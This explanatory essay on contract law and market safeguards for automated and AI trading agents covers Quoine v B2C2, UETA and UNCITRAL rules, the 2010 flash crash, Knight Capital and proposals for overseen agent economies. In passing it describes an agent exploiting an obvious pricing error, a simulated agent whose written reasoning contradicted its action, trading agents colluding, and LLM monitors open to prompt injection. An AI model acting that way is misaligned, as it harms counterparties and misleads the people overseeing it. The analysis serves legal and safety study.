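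Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine to trade with. On 19 April the platform calculated from the nearly empty order book that they might not be able to repay it, and automatically started buying ether with their bitcoin at the best available price. At first it paid about 0.04 bitcoin per ether for Pulsar, which was normal. When those offers ran out, it paid up to 1 bitcoin. Eventually the cheapest offers left were B2C2's, at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin, and the platform accepted them.

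B2C2's software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the platform. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of the program, had added a fallback price to keep it running if there were too few orders to use. He first set this price close to infinity, then at about 50 bitcoin, and in June 2016 at 10. He told the court that the price had to be good enough that B2C2 "would not regret it" if someone accepted.

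For 309.2518 ether, which was worth about 12.4 bitcoin at the usual rate, B2C2 received 3,092.517116 bitcoin. At the approximate dollar rates B2C2's software used, the ether was worth about $15,500 and the bitcoin $3.7 million.

Pulsar had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account. The platform took more than 3,000 anyway and left a negative balance, because nobody had programmed it to check whether a customer could pay. Mario Gomez Lozada, Quoine's chief technology officer, admitted that this was poor design. With such a check, the platform would have spent only the 13.5 bitcoin. To protect B2C2, its program capped the ether it would sell in one order, but it did not cap the bitcoin it could receive.

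### A day to reverse, 34 months to argue

| Event | When | Time after B2C2's sale |
|---|---|---|
| The platform starts buying ether for Pulsar | 19 April 2017, 11.31 pm GMT | 21 minutes before |
| The platform accepts B2C2's offers | 19 April, 11.52 pm GMT | – |
| B2C2 emails Quoine about the trades | 20 April, 6.15 am | About 6 hours |
| Quoine reverses the trades | 20 April | About a day at most |
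| B2C2 sues | 18 May 2017 | 29 days |
| The trial begins | 21 November 2018 | 19 months |
| B2C2 wins at trial | 14 March 2019 | Almost 23 months |
| The appeal court rules | 24 February 2020 | 34 months |

The trial judge counted seven disputed trades and the appeal majority counted 13, but they agree on the amounts.

Quoine took only a day to reverse the trades, but that is slow for software. By then, B2C2's program had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Nobody argued that those sales prevented a reversal, but a buyer on another exchange would have had good reason to object if Quoine had tried to take the coins back.

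The courts left the amount Quoine owed in damages to be decided after the 2020 ruling. B2C2 had asked for the bitcoin itself, but the trial judge refused because its price had risen so much that handing it over would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

Part of the delay came from uncertainty about the law. In December 2017 the trial judge, Simon Thorley, declined to decide the case without a full trial. Wong (2017), in *S'pore's 1st bitcoin lawsuit*, reported that Thorley had questioned whether existing laws could deal adequately with computer errors. The appeal majority thought the existing laws could do so with some adjustment, but accepted that legislation might become appropriate later.

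### Why the trades stood

Quoine's terms said that an order was "irreversible" once the platform had filled it. But four weeks before the trades, Quoine had also posted a risk statement on its website saying that it might cancel a transaction based on an "aberrant value". Both courts held that this statement wasn't part of the contract, because Quoine had uploaded it without telling users that it changed their terms. The appeal majority added that the statement would not have helped Quoine anyway, because it covered orders that Quoine's system had got wrong, and here each program had offered or accepted exactly the price its rules produced.

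Quoine therefore relied mainly on the law of mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void, as if it had never existed, when one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knows about the mistake. If the other side only ought to have known, a court can set the contract aside under equity, a more flexible set of rules, but only if that side also behaved unconscionably.

The Singapore Court of Appeal rejected this defence by four judges to one. The majority held that the two customers had not been mistaken about a term, and the dissenting judge largely agreed on that point. The customers' mistake was about the circumstances of the deal, because they had assumed that the platform would work properly. The majority compared this with an 1871 English case in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats thinking they were old. A buyer's false belief about the quality of goods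 doesn't undo a sale if the seller never promised that quality, even when the seller knows what the buyer believes.

The majority then considered what B2C2 would have needed to know if there had been a mistake about a term. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the judges looked at the programmer, Boonen. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of such a mistake.

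They agreed with the trial judge that he hadn't. Boonen thought such a trade was unlikely and had never considered the platform's forced purchases. He mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 from a loss. He also wanted B2C2 to profit if such a trade happened, which the trial judge called opportunistic but "in no respect sinister".

The trial judge had considered only what the programmer knew when writing the code. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* notes that the appeal court extended the period to the moment of the contract. If Boonen had noticed on 15 April that a fault was emptying Quoine's order book, and had left his program running to profit from other people's mistakes, his innocent reasons from June 2016 would not have protected him.

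Quoine also asked the court to imagine the two sides meeting on a trading floor, where no sane person would have agreed to the price. The majority called this "wholly artificial". Both sides had chosen to trade through programs without reserving a right to review the results, so the majority would not add one.

### The case for undoing them

Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He gave great weight to the email B2C2 sent at 6.15 the next morning, whose subject line began "Major Quoine database breakdown". The first person at B2C2 to see the trades knew immediately that something had gone badly wrong.

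Mance would have asked whether every reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have concluded that the trades resulted from a fundamental error. If so, a court could set them aside. He called computers "outworkers, not overlords", and reasoned that people who use them don't thereby accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

He also showed how hard the majority's test is to meet. Boonen would have needed to know in advance that every trade at 10 bitcoin would be a mistake. Because Boonen could imagine an extraordinary market event that would justify such a price, B2C2 could keep its profit even though no such event had occurred. B2C2 could easily have checked for one, since it was connected to 15 exchanges.

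Mance did not think Quoine's carelessness decided the case, and pointed out that a mouse chewing through a cable could have caused the same failure. He would have applied equity because it lets a court protect an innocent third party who has since bought the bitcoin.

The majority thought the email showed only what Boonen believed after the trades. It also worried about judges reviewing whether a completed bargain was reasonable, which is a serious concern for ordinary bad deals. If an agent pays $1,400 for a $1,000 laptop, the cause could be an error, a shortage or poor bargaining. But that sale would stand under Mance's test, because a fundamental error isn't the only explanation. His approach works less well when trading is fast, since a program can resell what it bought long before anyone notices the error.

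### When nobody typed in the price

The majority limited its analysis to deterministic programs. Language models usually aren't deterministic, but the main difference is that a developer may not know a model's answer until it appears, even after configuring the model to answer the same prompt almost identically each time. The courts could examine Boonen's reasons because he had chosen the number 10, but nobody had decided beforehand that an agent in Project Deal would sell a broken folding bike for $65.

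The legal writers Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, whom the Singapore Court of Appeal quotes, doubted that the approach worked even for simple programs, calling it "unrealistic to attribute knowledge of a future mistake to a past programmer". Their objection is stronger for AI agents, because the "programmer" might be the company that trained the model, the business that built the agent or the user who wrote its instructions. Thorley expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

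There is also a good argument that the reasoning does carry over. The majority said that a programmer need not foresee the exact mistake, only the type. Nik Yeo and Joseph Farmer, two other commentators quoted in the judgment, had suggested that it need not matter if the particular error arises after the last human act. The court's test also covers what the person running the program knows. If a user tells an agent to look for prices with a missing zero and buy before the seller notices, the user is plainly trying to exploit mistakes, whatever the agent writes to the seller.

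The case is harder when an agent spots the error by itself. Suppose a shop's software lists a $1,200 laptop for $12. A buyer's agent, told only to find cheap laptops, notes in its log that the price is probably a mistake and orders 20. The user doesn't know about the mistake and had no plan to exploit anyone, so under the majority's approach the contracts would probably stand. If an employee had placed the order, a court would normally treat the employee's knowledge as the company's.

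Lauren Henry Scholz argued in *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017) that courts should treat some programs in a similar way. When people can't follow how a program reaches its decisions, she would treat it as a "constructive agent" of the company using it, at least when deciding whether a contract exists. A court that accepted this might go further and count the note in the log as the user's knowledge.

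The log would be imperfect evidence, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what it does. In one of the simulated negotiations described earlier, an agent wrote that a purchase would lose money and agreed to it anyway. Mance's test avoids this problem because the court considers what a reasonable trader would conclude from a $12 laptop and doesn't have to decide whether software can know anything. That makes the dissent easier to apply to language models than the majority's reasoning.

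### Two agents under American law

The Singapore judgment doesn't bind courts in the United States, where every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. The federal E-SIGN Act also stops courts from rejecting a contract solely because electronic agents helped form it, as long as their actions are legally attributable to the person being bound.

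UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without a person's review. That covers both a simple stock-ordering program and an AI agent. The official commentary anticipated software that could learn from experience and write its own instructions, and said that courts could interpret the definition to take those abilities into account.

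Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A deal between agents therefore isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Ordinary contract law still applies, so the deal can still be invalid for other reasons, such as fraud or mistake.

Section 10 lets people undo some of their own errors. If someone orders 100 lamps from a website instead of 10, and the site gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error, they can get out of the order. They must promptly notify the seller and take reasonable steps to return the lamps, and they can't have benefited from them. The seller's terms can't remove this right.

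The right doesn't seem to cover a deal between two agents. It protects an individual who makes an error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". If the buyer's agent misreads the quantity, no individual has made the error. If the user types 100 by mistake in the instructions for her own agent, she has made the error, but in dealing with her own software, not the seller's. A court could read the words broadly enough to cover her, but that isn't their natural meaning.

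If the user approves the finished basket on the seller's checkout page, she is dealing with the seller's software herself. But if the page shows "100 lamps" and lets her change the number, she has had the chance to correct it, so she would probably lose the right anyway.

Another part of section 10 could help two businesses that use agents. If they agree on a security procedure to detect transmission errors and only one follows it, that business can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. Checking the hash of a basket might count as such a procedure. It would catch a quantity that changed in transit, but not an agent's decision to buy 100 lamps when its user needed 10.

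For everything else, the section refers back to the contract and the ordinary law of mistake. That law may allow relief more readily in the United States than in Singapore. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary that American courts often follow, allows relief for one side's mistake about a basic assumption if the mistake greatly affects the exchange and that side didn't bear the risk. It also requires that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

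The assumption that Quoine's platform would work properly might qualify, even though it wasn't a term of the trades. B2C2 could reply that anyone who trades under a clause that completed orders are irreversible has accepted the risk. An American court could therefore still side with B2C2, but it would have more grounds to side with Quoine.

### Surprises under the UNCITRAL Model Law

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. Under it, as under UETA, a contract isn't invalid just because no person reviewed what the automated systems did. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding who is legally treated as having taken a program's action. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take it.

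If a shopper uses an agent to buy a desk, the buyer is therefore the shopper, not the company that trained the model, so the seller knows whom to bill. Like the card rules, this doesn't determine whether the agent's developer must repay the shopper.

The model law also addresses unexpected actions, which UETA does not do directly. When a system does something that the party using it could not reasonably have expected, the other party can't rely on that action if it knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the action was unexpected. In the laptop example, the shop could argue that it had no reason to expect its agent to offer a $1,200 computer for $12, and that any buyer should have realised this.

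This rule is closer to Mance's approach than to the majority's, because it focuses on the surprising action instead of the programmer's motives. Quoine might still have lost under it, because a company that switches off its alerts and doesn't check its customers' balances could reasonably expect some strange trades. The answer might also depend on when the judges assessed B2C2's knowledge, because nobody there knew about the trades at 11.52 pm, but somebody did by 6.15 the next morning.

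Language models create another difficulty for the rule, because if everyone knows that agents sometimes do strange things, a court may say that their users should expect it. A shop that has read about agents accepting absurd offers would then find it harder to claim surprise when its own agent accepts one. It would be better for the court to ask whether the shop could have expected this particular sort of action, since otherwise the rule would help users less the more unpredictable their agents were.

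A business can rely on the rule about surprises only if the country whose law governs its contract has enacted the model law.

### Blaming the software

Recent decisions and laws mostly do not treat AI as separately responsible. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The claim was about misleading information, not a contract between two programs, but the decision shows that a company can expect little sympathy when it denies responsibility for its agent.

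Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused harm autonomously. The law leaves other defences available, such as a lack of causation, and doesn't determine whether a bad bargain is binding. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the appeals court likewise treated a shopping assistant as something its user operated, but it was interpreting a hacking law.

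The Law Commission of England and Wales raised the concern in its discussion paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2025) that when a system acts with little human control, it may be difficult to find any person who is legally responsible for harm it causes, and the AI itself can't be sued. Attribution partly solves this problem for contracts by identifying the buyer and seller, but it doesn't determine who should pay for an agent's poor judgement when the user, the business that built the agent and the model's developer each controlled part of it.

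Companies can deal with obvious errors in their contracts without waiting for new laws. Two businesses could agree that either may cancel a trade if its price is more than 50 per cent away from the average on three other exchanges. Stock exchanges already cancel some trades under similar rules. The time limit for cancelling would need as much care as the price limit. If Quoine and its users had allowed one hour, the right to cancel would have expired unused at 12.52 am, more than five hours before B2C2's email, unless another program had been monitoring prices overnight.

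## The 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital: how fast markets got their brakes

Programs have traded with each other on stock and futures exchanges for decades, so exchanges have the longest record of what can go wrong. Two of the best-documented failures happened in the United States, and neither involved a language model. On 6 May 2010, share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital bought and sold billions of dollars of shares by mistake in 45 minutes.

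### Half an hour in May 2010

The crash started in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Investors use the contract to bet on the whole market or protect themselves against a fall. The main account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate American futures and share trading.

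Investors were already nervous about European government debt when, at 2.32 pm New York time, a mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the company's program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours, using a mixture of human traders and programs that also considered the price.

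Trading volume was a poor guide to how much selling the market could absorb. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, even though no new buyers want to keep any.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, did pass contracts around in this way. Between 2.45:13 and 2.45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings (FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*). The E-mini's price fell by 1.7 per cent in those 15 seconds.

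At 2.45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, automatically paused trading for five seconds. Its software had detected that further selling was about to trigger stop-loss orders (standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a certain level), and those sales could have pushed the price much lower. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but nobody can know what would have happened without it.

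The five-second pause didn't cover individual shares. Many firms that normally traded those shares had programmed their own systems to stop after a sudden price move so that a person could check what was happening. This was sensible for each firm, but together the stops removed many of the buyers. Some of the remaining offers were "stub quotes", absurd prices that firms had posted only because the rules required them to quote something. As with B2C2's fallback price of 10 bitcoin, nobody expected a trade at these prices, but shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent and some other shares sold for $100,000.

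The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out about $1 trillion in market value (CNNMoney, 2010). By 3 pm, most shares were back near their earlier prices.

That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices more than 60 per cent away from where the shares had traded just before the crash. Trades closer to the earlier price stood. Someone who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but someone who sold one for $17 lost $23 because that price was only 57.5 per cent below the earlier one.

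### What caused the crash

The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, and other researchers and the futures exchange disputed it. The exchange pointed out that the mutual-fund company's sale made up less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program ran. The regulators' own figures show that the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. It sold the other 40,000 afterwards, mostly while prices were rising. The sale could still have started the fall in a nervous market, but it can't have been enough to push prices down on its own.

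The economists David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara found that trading had been growing more one-sided for hours before the crash. This made it riskier for firms to keep offering to buy, which left the market fragile. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen instead stress the breakdown of trading between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index. Traders normally keep the two prices together by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, which also gives sellers in one market access to buyers in the other.

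In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large E-mini orders that he meant to cancel (spoofing), including on the day of the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. But his program had stopped several minutes before prices hit bottom, and Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin, who later studied the crash, considered it unlikely that he had caused it. They blamed market conditions and the way the large sale was carried out. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, had concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", which still seems right.

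### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new service for small investors' orders, so Knight updated its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the disaster to the days before, when a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require anyone to check the work.

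The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had activated Power Peg, so orders for the new service started the old function on that server.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest the function. If a customer ordered 1,000 shares, the server could now buy them and keep buying.

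Knight's staff had plenty of time to catch the fault before the market opened at 9.30 am. From 8.01 am, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but the company hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once trading began, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 companies. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had to buy back $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. In 37 stocks, it accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by over 10 per cent, so its mistake also changed the prices other investors got.

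### The people watching the screens

Senior staff noticed at the opening that an internal account was filling up unusually fast. The account held trades the system couldn't match to an order. It had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account also held trades from other sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

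Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that worked properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic stop set at $2 million would have acted in about a second. Even a person who decided quickly and disconnected the router after five minutes would have left Knight with about $740 million of unwanted positions. The real pace varied, but at anything near this speed a supervisor can only limit a loss that is already very large.

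A broker that disconnects over a false alarm fails its customers, which may explain why Knight's staff tried to repair the system first. An automatic limit can act before anyone has to make that choice, but one set too low will sometimes block legitimate orders.

American rules already required such a limit. In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC had adopted its market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls blocking orders that exceed their capital limits, appear to be duplicates or have an unreasonable price or size. Knight's compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but hadn't considered what would happen if the router failed. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when a system traded on leftover test data, and it had fixed little beyond that problem.

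Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

### What each brake catches

Brokers apply the pre-trade limits, and exchanges operate the other three brakes in the table. The numbers are for larger US-listed shares during the main part of the trading day.

| Brake | How it works | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
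| Pre-trade limit | The broker's software rejects an order before it reaches an exchange | Duplicates, oversized orders, and totals above the broker's limit | A mistaken order of ordinary size |
| Price band | Exchanges block trades more than about 5 per cent from the recent average price, and stop trading in the share for five minutes if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds | A share about to sell for one cent | Buying far too many shares at a normal price |
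| Market-wide halt | All share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, again at 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent | A general panic | A fault in a few shares |
| Cancellation | An exchange undoes a trade at a clearly erroneous price, usually after a request within 30 minutes | A price error that got past the other checks | A bad price just inside the threshold |

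Cancelling trades helped Knight very little, because the New York Stock Exchange did so in only six stocks whose prices had moved especially far. Knight's main error was in how much it traded, and the investors on the other side had no reason to think anything was wrong.

Market-wide trading halts were introduced after the crash of October 1987. In May 2010 a halt required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, which fell by about 9.2 per cent at its worst, so trading continued. *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* called for "deep breath mechanisms" that would give markets time to recover. The SEC approved five-minute pauses for individual shares in June 2010, five weeks after the flash crash. Price bands, which block bad trades instead of reacting to them, started in April 2013.

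These pauses did not stop Knight either. They applied only from 9.45 am each day, 15 minutes after Knight's router began trading, and only price moves triggered them. A stock's price could stay within the permitted range while Knight bought thousands of times as many shares as a customer had ordered.

Halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Investors then struggled to value funds that held the paused shares, and some funds sold for much less than their holdings were worth. Traders may also rush to sell before an expected halt, which makes the halt more likely.

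### Auctions that remove the gain from being first

A different remedy changes how an exchange matches orders. Exchanges normally process them one at a time, in order of arrival, so a trader can profit by being a few millionths of a second faster. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and match them all at a single price.

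Suppose a trading firm has offered to sell 100 shares at $10.00 each when news arrives that makes each share worth $10.05. The firm tries to withdraw its offer while four fast traders try to accept it. If one of the traders gets there first, it pays $1,000 for shares worth $1,005, and the firm loses $5. If all five are equally fast, the firm has a one-in-five chance of withdrawing in time, so its expected loss is $4. It has to recover such losses by charging ordinary investors slightly more.

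If auctions run every 100 milliseconds and the news arrives 40 milliseconds into an interval, the firm has 60 milliseconds to withdraw its offer. If it doesn't, the four traders have to outbid one another, and a bid of $10.01 will lose to a bid of $10.04. Competition pushes the price close to $10.05, so most of the $5 goes to the firm and hardly any to the fastest trader.

Speed would still matter if news came right at the end of an interval, when one trader could respond in time and another couldn't. If the faster trader is ahead by a tenth of a millisecond, this would happen with about one piece of news in 1,000. Budish and his co-authors argue that traders would have little reason to pay for such a small advantage.

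Their evidence came from price gaps between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index. The typical profitable gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. Traders had spent heavily on speed, and that profit simply went to whoever was now fastest. Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill later studied the London Stock Exchange and estimated that ending these speed races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17 per cent.

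Exchanges have been slow to adopt batch auctions for their main markets, and some earn money by selling faster connections. In March 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange replaced auctions every five seconds with continuous trading. Batch auctions also wouldn't have saved Knight, whose router would have sent unwanted orders to one auction after another.

### Central banks and AI agents

Most high-frequency trading programs are much faster than a language model, which may need a second or more to write an answer. An AI agent would be more useful for choosing a strategy while ordinary software places the orders. Many agents could then choose the same strategy, which would be dangerous even if none of them were fast.

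In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system, warned that trading models might learn that market stress was profitable and act to cause it. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the authorities' "wait-and-see approach" (Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*). The Bank rejected that description and said it was already running simulations, including tests of "herding", in which many traders make the same move together (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

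Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gave more detail in *Agents of change* (June 2026). The Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. She also raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She doubted that firms could keep a person involved in every action an agent takes.

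Breeden was describing a future risk, because trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Seers (2026) cites a survey in which 52 per cent of finance firms said they already used agentic AI, but that figure covers any use, not just trading.

A market-wide halt already stops AI agents along with everyone else, because price moves trigger it, whoever placed the orders. A new kill switch would have to do something existing halts can't, such as disconnecting every agent that runs on a particular faulty model. The exchange would need to know which orders came from that model, and cutting them off might also remove many of the buyers, as firms' own automatic stops did in 2010.

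In the autumn, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents might collude, increase volatility and make it harder to find buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, cites recent incidents as further evidence that single agents and groups of agents are hard to control. Its summary links this difficulty mainly to cyberattacks and operational failures. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee also considered agents at different institutions reacting to similar information.

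### Markets without an exchange

Exchanges could adopt these brakes because an operator runs each market, one Accenture share is the same as any other, and a regulator can make all the exchanges follow one rule. Often, none of these conditions holds for purchases by shopping agents.

A price band needs a reference price. An exchange can calculate one from the last five minutes of trading, but nobody can do that for the broken folding bike in Project Deal. A reference price would be easier to find for a new laptop that 30 shops sell. Batch auctions also work best for identical goods, since a marketplace that collected restaurant offers in batches would still have to compare different meals.

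A market-wide halt requires someone who can stop all the trading. A marketplace can suspend sales on its own site, and a card network can decline payments from a faulty agent. With x402, however, a seller that loses one facilitator may be able to use another, so no single company can stop every payment.

Pre-trade limits are the easiest of the four brakes to copy because the control Knight lacked belonged inside a single firm. A business can cap what its agent spends without an exchange or a reference price. But the cap has to block payments automatically, and someone has to test it. Knight had a $2 million limit and a legal duty to control its orders, and it still lost $460 million.

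Shopping has some natural protection against mistakes spreading. If an agent pays too much for an espresso grinder, the price of office chairs doesn't change. In 2010, by contrast, traders who bought the falling E-mini also sold related funds and shares, which spread the fall between markets within minutes. People also mostly buy grinders to use rather than resell, so a mistake is less likely to pass from one buyer to the next.

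Small purchases by agents could still add up to large losses, as Knight's mistaken trades did at an average of only about 100 shares each. Programs can also react to each other outside a stock exchange. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers offering a book about flies for more than $1 million. One seller's program apparently set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the second set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the higher one passed $23 million before someone intervened. The loop ran for days, apparently without costing anyone money, because no buyer wanted the book at that price.

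An error in the other direction would attract buyers. Suppose a hotel lists 300 rooms at $20 instead of $200. People might take an afternoon to find the offer, while agents that monitor prices could book every room in seconds and cost the hotel $54,000. If the hotel's software paused sales after 20 bookings in a minute, the loss would be $3,600. The same rule would hold up a coach party that needed 25 rooms, but the party could wait for the front desk to approve the booking.

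## Proposals for markets made of agents

A stock exchange has an operator that can pause trading, but nobody runs the open market in which agents buy grinders and web pages. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose designing such markets deliberately, with limits in place before most of the trading starts. The group is based at Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google, which developed AP2.

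### Sealed and open economies

The DeepMind group uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. Such an economy is intentional if somebody designed it and emergent if it grew out of many separate decisions to use agents. It is permeable if events inside it can affect the ordinary economy and vice versa, and impermeable otherwise. Microsoft's simulated restaurant market was intentional and impermeable, since no real diner could lose money. Project Deal was also intentional, but it was partly permeable because its agents traded real belongings.

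The researchers expect that, without a change of course, agents will take part in the existing economy, an outcome they call an emergent and highly permeable agent economy. They cite the 2010 flash crash as a warning of how a failure among programs could spread to everyone else, although the causes of that crash are more disputed than their account suggests.

They accept that a completely sealed economy would be useless, since its agents couldn't buy real goods such as a desk. A separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for dollars, would be a partial barrier. If a firm converted $500 a month, a fault in the agents' market could cost it that $500 but couldn't reach its bank account. A wallet with $500 in it gives one firm the same protection, but a separate currency would also let whoever controls the exchange slow withdrawals for everybody during a crisis.

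No single firm can create this barrier. If one shop accepts only the agents' currency and its competitor takes dollars, customers may go to the competitor.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, calls for more separation, with people verifying agents' financial transactions before they affect real-world systems. The researchers worry that many limited agents could together become as capable as a person at almost any task without anyone noticing. *Virtual Agent Economies* says that real-time human oversight will often be impossible, but the two positions are compatible if few transactions leave the sandbox. For example, agents could trade 10,000 times during the day, and a person could approve one payment for the balance in the evening without seeing the decisions behind it.

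### High-frequency negotiation

*Virtual Agent Economies* predicts "high-frequency negotiation", in which personal assistants bargain faster and faster to get their users better deals. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) contrasts people, who decide over minutes to days, with agents that respond in milliseconds. Most language models take longer than that to write an offer, but they are much faster than a person negotiating by email.

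Faster bargaining can waste money. If two agents are haggling over a rent of about $1,000, and $5 of extra computing would let either side move the rent by $20 in its favour, both have a reason to spend it. If both do, the rent stays the same and the landlord and tenant have spent $10 between them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the extra computing could instead be seen as effort spent on reaching agreement. That is plausible when there is more to discuss than the price. A tenant who cares about the moving date and a landlord who wants a longer lease may both gain from another 50 messages.

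The researchers also worry that people with better agents will keep getting better deals. They propose an auction, based on an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which every user starts with the same amount of agent currency and the agents bid for shared resources such as computing time. The outcome is fair in Dworkin's sense if nobody would rather have another person's purchases and leftover currency than their own. If two users want the same holiday flat, one agent could also give way in return for currency to spend on something its user wants more.

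The researchers acknowledge that some agents would bid better than others even with equal budgets. People without agents would also need another way to take part.

### Programs that supervise programs

*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes three tiers of oversight. One set of programs monitors the market, enforces basic rules and flags suspicious activity. A second set can temporarily hold an account or transaction while it gathers evidence. Human experts review only the most complex, unusual or high-stakes cases. All three tiers depend on tamper-proof records of what each agent did.

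The number of false alarms determines whether this would work. Suppose a market handles a million purchases a day, of which 100 are harmful. An overseer that catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest would flag 99 harmful purchases and about 1,000 honest ones. If people spent five minutes on each, the market would need about a dozen full-time reviewers, who would spend roughly 90 per cent of their time on honest purchases. The second tier would therefore have to clear most of the flagged purchases without human review.

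An overseer built on a language model could also be vulnerable to prompt injection in the messages it reads. AP2 avoids this risk by requiring deterministic code for its checks, but such code can't detect new kinds of fraud.

### Better matches and crowded markets

Economists have been more interested in the costs that agents could reduce. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) starts from Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that firms exist partly because of the costs of using markets. If agents can find suppliers, negotiate and monitor contracts at very low cost, a company may start buying services it used to provide for itself.

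Negotiations between agents may also last much longer than those between people, even though each message would take less time. People settle partly because their time is valuable, whereas an agent can keep dozens of negotiations open for months. The economists give the example of an agent that starts negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026.

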